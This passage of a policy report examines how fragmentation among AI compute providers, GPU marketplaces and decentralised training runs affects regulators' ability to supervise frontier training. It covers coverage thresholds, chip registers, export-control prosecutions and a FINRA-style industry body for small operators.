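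A regulator could deal with neocloud companies much as it would with a hyperscaler, because each has executives, a head office and buildings. ABI Research's *Number of Neocloud-Operated Data Centers* (2026) counts 696 neocloud data centres in 2026. Some neoclouds lease space from a specialist landlord, so inspectors could also ask the landlord about power use and access to the building.

Debt could make neoclouds harder to fine. CoreWeave's interest bill was $846 million for the quarter, or 23% of its revenue, so a fine that a hyperscaler could easily pay might leave CoreWeave unable to repay its lenders. Many other neoclouds are in a weaker position. The research firm GlobalData expects those without strong financial backing to merge or sell themselves (Gibson, 2026, *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure*).

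Fragmentation could partly reverse without regulatory action. Nvidia, which has supported some neoclouds' borrowing, has become more cautious. The share of its data-centre sales that went to buyers other than hyperscalers fell by about a percentage point in the quarter reported in November 2026. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) links the fall to tighter financing terms, but such a small change in one quarter does not establish a trend.

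Even if the number of operators grows, a few customers could end up using most of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. A regulator could then learn about most frontier compute from two developers, regardless of who owned the chips.

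If frontier compute were split among many operators, no single operator would see everything a developer was doing. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX, and in 2026 it also committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, according to Gibson. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) explains that the largest developers also limit what a neocloud can see, usually by renting whole machines and giving the operator little access to their systems. An inspector who visited a neocloud might find out how many chips a developer was renting, but not which model it was training. Supervising ten large operators would still be manageable if the regulator combined their billing records and could question the developer directly.

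### Small sites behind one platform

Some companies rent out chips they don't own. Vast.ai, for example, runs a marketplace for other owners' capacity, according to its guide *What Is a Neocloud?*. Another marketplace, Shadeform, offered chips from 23 providers in late 2025 and had raised only $2 million, according to *Shadeform* by Nanos, Nishball and Patel.

A regulator could order such a platform to identify its customers, keep records and drop any chip owner that broke the rules. Inspectors would learn little about the hardware by visiting the platform's office. They could count the chips at the owners' sites, but the owners might know only that the platform had rented the chips out. A large fine would be hard to collect from a company with $2 million in funding, so the regulator's most useful sanction would be to forbid chip owners from supplying it.

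Nobody knows exactly how many companies rent out AI chips. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), a ranking by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked 209 providers in November 2025, up from 124 in October 2024. A trade index by Viabandwidth (2026) lists 588, including 53 marketplaces. The totals differ partly because the index includes many general web hosts that also rent out some AI chips.

Both totals probably exaggerate how fragmented the hardware is. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) reports that in many tests of small providers, the machines' internet addresses belonged to Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon. These providers were apparently reselling capacity from much larger operators, so a duty on those operators would reach the resellers too. The 84 providers that SemiAnalysis rated accounted for 95% of the market by volume, so the other 125 shared about 5%, an average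 of 0.04% each.

Small platforms may lack the capacity to meet even basic requirements. In an earlier edition of its GPU cloud rankings, SemiAnalysis found that some marketplaces and some of the companies whose chips they offered had no standard security certification, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*.

Some platforms also object to oversight on principle. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes Akash, a marketplace whose founders want anyone to be able to run AI models without restrictions. Kembery doubts that such a platform would check its customers voluntarily, and notes that customers who value privacy could move to another one if it did. But Akash had only 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2024, and a platform that size is more of a concern for hacking or for running finished models than for frontier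 training.

### Training on pooled machines

A single organisation can control a training run that uses several data centres. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call a run "distributed" if one organisation coordinates it across distant sites, and "decentralised" if many parties contribute machines without a central coordinator. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites. Inspectors would have more buildings to visit, but a regulator could still stop the run with an order to one company.

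Decentralised runs are much smaller. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers a model learns and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The table applies this formula to three pooled runs and compares them with Grok 4, for which Epoch AI has published an estimate.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Machines |
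|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Groups of at least eight Nvidia B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer chips |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Not public | Not public | About 5 × 10²⁶ | xAI's own data centre |

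Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training run for Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on standard tests. Meta released that model in July 2023, so the pooled run was almost three years behind. The run used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute and a twentieth of the EU's 10²⁵ notification threshold.

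A later pooled model, Orion-100B, has more parameters than Covenant-72B, and TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralised run ever announced. But it used only 48 A100s in five American data centres. Running at 40% of their top speed for a year, those chips would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations, less than half of Covenant-72B's total.

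So far, pooled runs have depended on an organiser that a regulator could find. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that one program admitted every new machine to the Pluralis run, and that the company Pluralis hosted the services that saved and monitored the model. The Covenant-72B run used a validator to choose which contributions to include, and participants exchanged their work through storage from one company, Cloudflare. A court could order Pluralis to stop admitting machines, or Cloudflare to close the storage accounts. It would have more trouble recalling a finished model once the developers had published it for anyone to download, as Covenant's did.

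Some developers want to remove these central points. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralised network would have no off-switch and no obvious person to hold accountable. When they wrote in 2025, no training project had become fully decentralised.

DiPaCo, a design from Google DeepMind, divides a model into 256 paths that can train at different sites. In Kembery's hypothetical example, a separate owner runs each path and none will cooperate, so stopping the model would require action against 256 entities, perhaps in many countries. Google ran the actual DiPaCo experiments itself.

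However, a regulator might not need all 256 owners to obey. If each owner independently had a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all would comply would be about two in a million, but on average only about 13 would continue. If those 13 could take over the whole network's work, they would need about 20 times as long to finish it. Partial enforcement could therefore make a large training run impractical, though it would do much less to stop people from running a finished model that fits on a few machines.

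### Would the largest operators stay ahead?

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest pooled training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years. At 20-fold annual growth, a successor to Covenant-72B could reach the EU's notification threshold in spring 2027.

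The difficulty of finding enough machines will probably slow the growth of pooled training runs. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak, if its machines had been suitable for AI training. The Bitcoin network suggests that more computing could be pooled. Its miners have spent about $30 billion on equipment, which would buy an AI data centre large enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. But miners earn money, and pooled training would need to offer something similar to attract that much investment. Epoch AI doesn't expect pooled runs to catch up with frontier runs this decade.

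Hyperscalers can also adopt any technique that improves pooled training. Kryś and colleagues expect them to do so quickly and to keep their lead, partly because they can afford chips with more high-speed memory. Google has already built a system that trains across distant data centres over ordinary internet connections and combines different generations of its chips (Google DeepMind, 2026). It was more than 20 times faster than conventional ways of keeping the sites synchronised.

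This argument is convincing for rules about the most capable models, because the largest operators will probably keep training them. It is weaker for rules meant to stop people from building a model with a particular dangerous ability. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of language ability halves about every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of 2.7 a year. If the compute used in pooled runs also grew 20-fold a year, those runs would in less than two years be able to match a model that now needs a thousand times more compute than they have, though the newest models would still be far ahead.

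That scenario is fast because it assumes that both trends continue and that pooled training wastes no compute. The Pluralis run was only 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests a longer timescale, in which regulators could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade. It also discusses the scholar Mueller's more sceptical view that controlling AI compute would require total control of the world's distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best.

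Pooled training has nearly kept pace with at least one forecast. In the newsletter Import AI (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that a pooled run would train a model with 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. Covenant-72B's developers published their results three months after that date.

### How many operators cover 90% of compute

Splitting up ownership has a large effect on coverage, the share of compute that a supervisor can check. Suppose five operators hold 71% of compute, as the hyperscalers did at the end of 2025, and every other operator holds 0.1%. To reach 90%, a supervisor has to add

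(90 − 71) / 0.1 = 190 operators

for a total of 195. If all operators held 0.1%, it would need 900.

An operator with 0.1% of the total would have about 20,000 H100-equivalents, since about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. That is ten times as many as the 2,000-chip operator in the earlier examples. The table also shows the results if each small operator has only 2,000 chips, or 0.01%. The cost estimates use the bank-supervision elasticity of 0.6 and assume that the five large operators are equal in size.

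| Who holds the compute | Operators needed for 90% | Supervisory cost, as a multiple of watching five operators with 71% |
|---|---|---|
| Five hold 71%, the rest 0.1% each | 195 | 2.9 |
| Five hold 71%, the rest 0.01% each | 1,905 | 5.9 |
| All hold 0.1% | 900 | 9.2 |
| All hold 0.01% | 9,000 | 23 |

If each small operator held 0.1% of the compute, supervising the last 19 percentage points would cost about twice as much as supervising the first 71. If the remaining operators couldn't train dangerous models, a government might reasonably supervise only the first 71% and check the other operators only for suspicious customers.

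The real market is less fragmented than these examples, because CoreWeave and several other companies each have much more than 0.1% of the compute. A supervisor that started with the largest would need far fewer than 190 more operators. It would also need either authority over them or their cooperation, and some are in China.

### Which advantages of concentration would weaken

The five mechanisms that can make large operators easier to regulate would not all weaken together.

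| Mechanism | More companies with large sites | Small sites behind one platform | Separate owners pooling machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' limited time | Weakens a little: there are more companies, but still few enough to know well | Weakens for site inspections, but one platform can check customers for many sites | Weakens greatly: each run can have hundreds of contributors |
| Capacity to comply | Mostly holds: a large site earns enough to pay for specialists | Weakens for chip owners unless the platform does the work | Weakens greatly: someone lending a home computer has no compliance staff |
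| Reputation | Partly holds: the company may be little known, but it needs its lenders and largest customers | Weakens for chip owners, whose names customers may never see | Weakens for contributors, though an organiser may still value its name |
| Government contracts | Weakens: fewer of the companies sell to governments | Weakens: most small sites have no such contracts | Almost disappears |
| Fixed premises | Holds: a large site is costly to abandon | Weakens: owners can move a few servers | Weakens greatly: contributors can be in homes in many countries |

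Security tests offer some evidence that concern for reputation can still influence neoclouds. SemiAnalysis tested 25 providers between April and July 2026 and found simple security weaknesses at many of them, some of which exposed customers' information. When a provider was slow to respond or hostile, the testers told its customers and investors. Every provider fixed the problems within 90 days, according to Nanos and colleagues. But these weaknesses endangered the neoclouds' own customers, and the share-price studies suggest that investors would care less if a neocloud rented chips to a criminal.

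### Small intermediaries in export-control cases

American prosecutions for smuggling AI chips to China show how hard it can be to punish a company with few assets. In October 2025, a small Texas company called Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months, using false paperwork and more than $50 million from China.

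Other cases involved companies that did little business besides the alleged exports. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with using a Florida company, Janford Realtor, to send 400 A100s to China. Despite its name, the company had never sold property, according to the indictment. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company founded shortly after the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips in October 2022.

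For comparison, Seagate, a large maker of hard drives, agreed in April 2023 to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million drives in breach of export rules. It could pay in instalments over five years because it had a continuing business. The Commerce Department also required audits and imposed a suspended five-year export ban, which it could activate if Seagate broke the agreement.

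Civil penalties under American export law can reach twice the value of a transaction. For $160 million of chips, that would be $320 million, which is more than Seagate's penalty, but a small trading company is unlikely to have that much. Audits and a suspended ban also do little to deter people who can close one company and open another, as some small internet-calling companies have done. Prosecutors can still seize chips and seek prison sentences for the owners, even if the company can't pay a fine.

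These cases don't show that small companies break the rules more often. Seagate's violations involved more sales than Hao Global's, and the cases include only people investigators caught. A company set up to smuggle chips is also more like a small reseller than like a neocloud that runs its own data centre.

### Thresholds, platform duties and registers

A size threshold would keep the number of supervised operators manageable. At the end of 2025, a threshold of 20,000 H100-equivalents would have covered at most 290 operators besides the five hyperscalers, and probably far fewer. It would also have covered the operators best able to train a large model alone. At 40% of their top speed, 20,000 H100s need about 145 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule would have to count all chips under common ownership together, so that a company couldn't avoid it by dividing them among subsidiaries.

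A threshold that exempts small operators would miss a developer that rented from several of them. Operators therefore also need to report their largest customers to a body that can add up each customer's use. Heim and colleagues, who proposed using compute providers as intermediaries, conclude that providers can probably tell large-scale training from other work without seeing a customer's code or data. They would extend record-keeping to domestic customers as well as foreign ones. But they warn that developers could move to countries with weaker oversight unless several governments adopt the scheme.

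Duties on platforms would work best where the platform controls access to the chips. A regulator could require each platform to verify its customers, list the owners of its chips and remove owners that refused inspection. Shadeform already shows customers which provider runs each machine and which security certificates that provider holds, so keeping a list of owners is feasible. The regulator could also require a financial guarantee from platforms with few assets and make large operators check their resellers. None of these duties would reach an owner who rented out chips privately.

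A register of large chip holdings would fill that gap. Owners would report how many chips they had and where, and the regulator would compare those reports with chipmakers' sales records to see how much of the compute it was missing. If registration started at 2,000 H100-equivalents, the 2025 stock of chips could have produced at most 10,000 registrations worldwide. The register would need frequent updates because companies resell chips, move them and go bankrupt. Thieves or foreign spies could use it, so the regulator would have to keep the locations secret.

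Registration couldn't cover everyone who might join a pooled run, because many contributors use ordinary consumer chips. But a large pooled run would be hard to organise secretly. Performing 10²⁵ operations in 40 days, the length of the Pluralis run, would take about 130,000 machines like those its contributors supplied. An organiser would have to advertise to recruit that many, so the regulator would probably hear about the run even if it couldn't stop it.

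### An industry body to examine small operators

A government could also leave the oversight of small operators to an industry body and supervise that body. The United States does this with stockbrokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit, oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms, most of them small. Nearly all brokers that deal with the public must join and pay its fees. FINRA examines each firm at least once every four years, and riskier ones more often. It can fine firms and ban individuals from the industry. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA's work.

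FINRA therefore has the powers that Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, lacked in the 1990s. A similar body for compute might not cost much. If each of the 190 smaller operators in the coverage example needed about 300 hours of examiners' time a year, as a smaller bank does, the body would need about 30 examiners. At $250,000 each, they would cost $7.5 million a year. That is about $2 a year for each H100-equivalent those operators held, or one hour's rent for an H100 that rents at $2 an hour.

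FINRA's approach also has limits. A 2019 study by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Many who lost their jobs over it found new ones in the industry within a year. Some brokerage firms have also closed without paying customers who won claims against them, so regular examinations don't ensure that companies with few assets can pay what they owe.

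An industry-funded compute body would need enough independence to discipline its funders and enough government oversight to satisfy the courts. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The body would face the same question if it tried to shut down an operator quickly.

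Membership would also have to be a condition of doing business. Brokers join FINRA because they can't legally serve most American investors unless they belong. A government could create a similar incentive by letting chipmakers sell large numbers of chips only to members, or by requiring developers to rent compute only from members. An operator abroad that already owned its chips and had foreign customers would have little reason to join.
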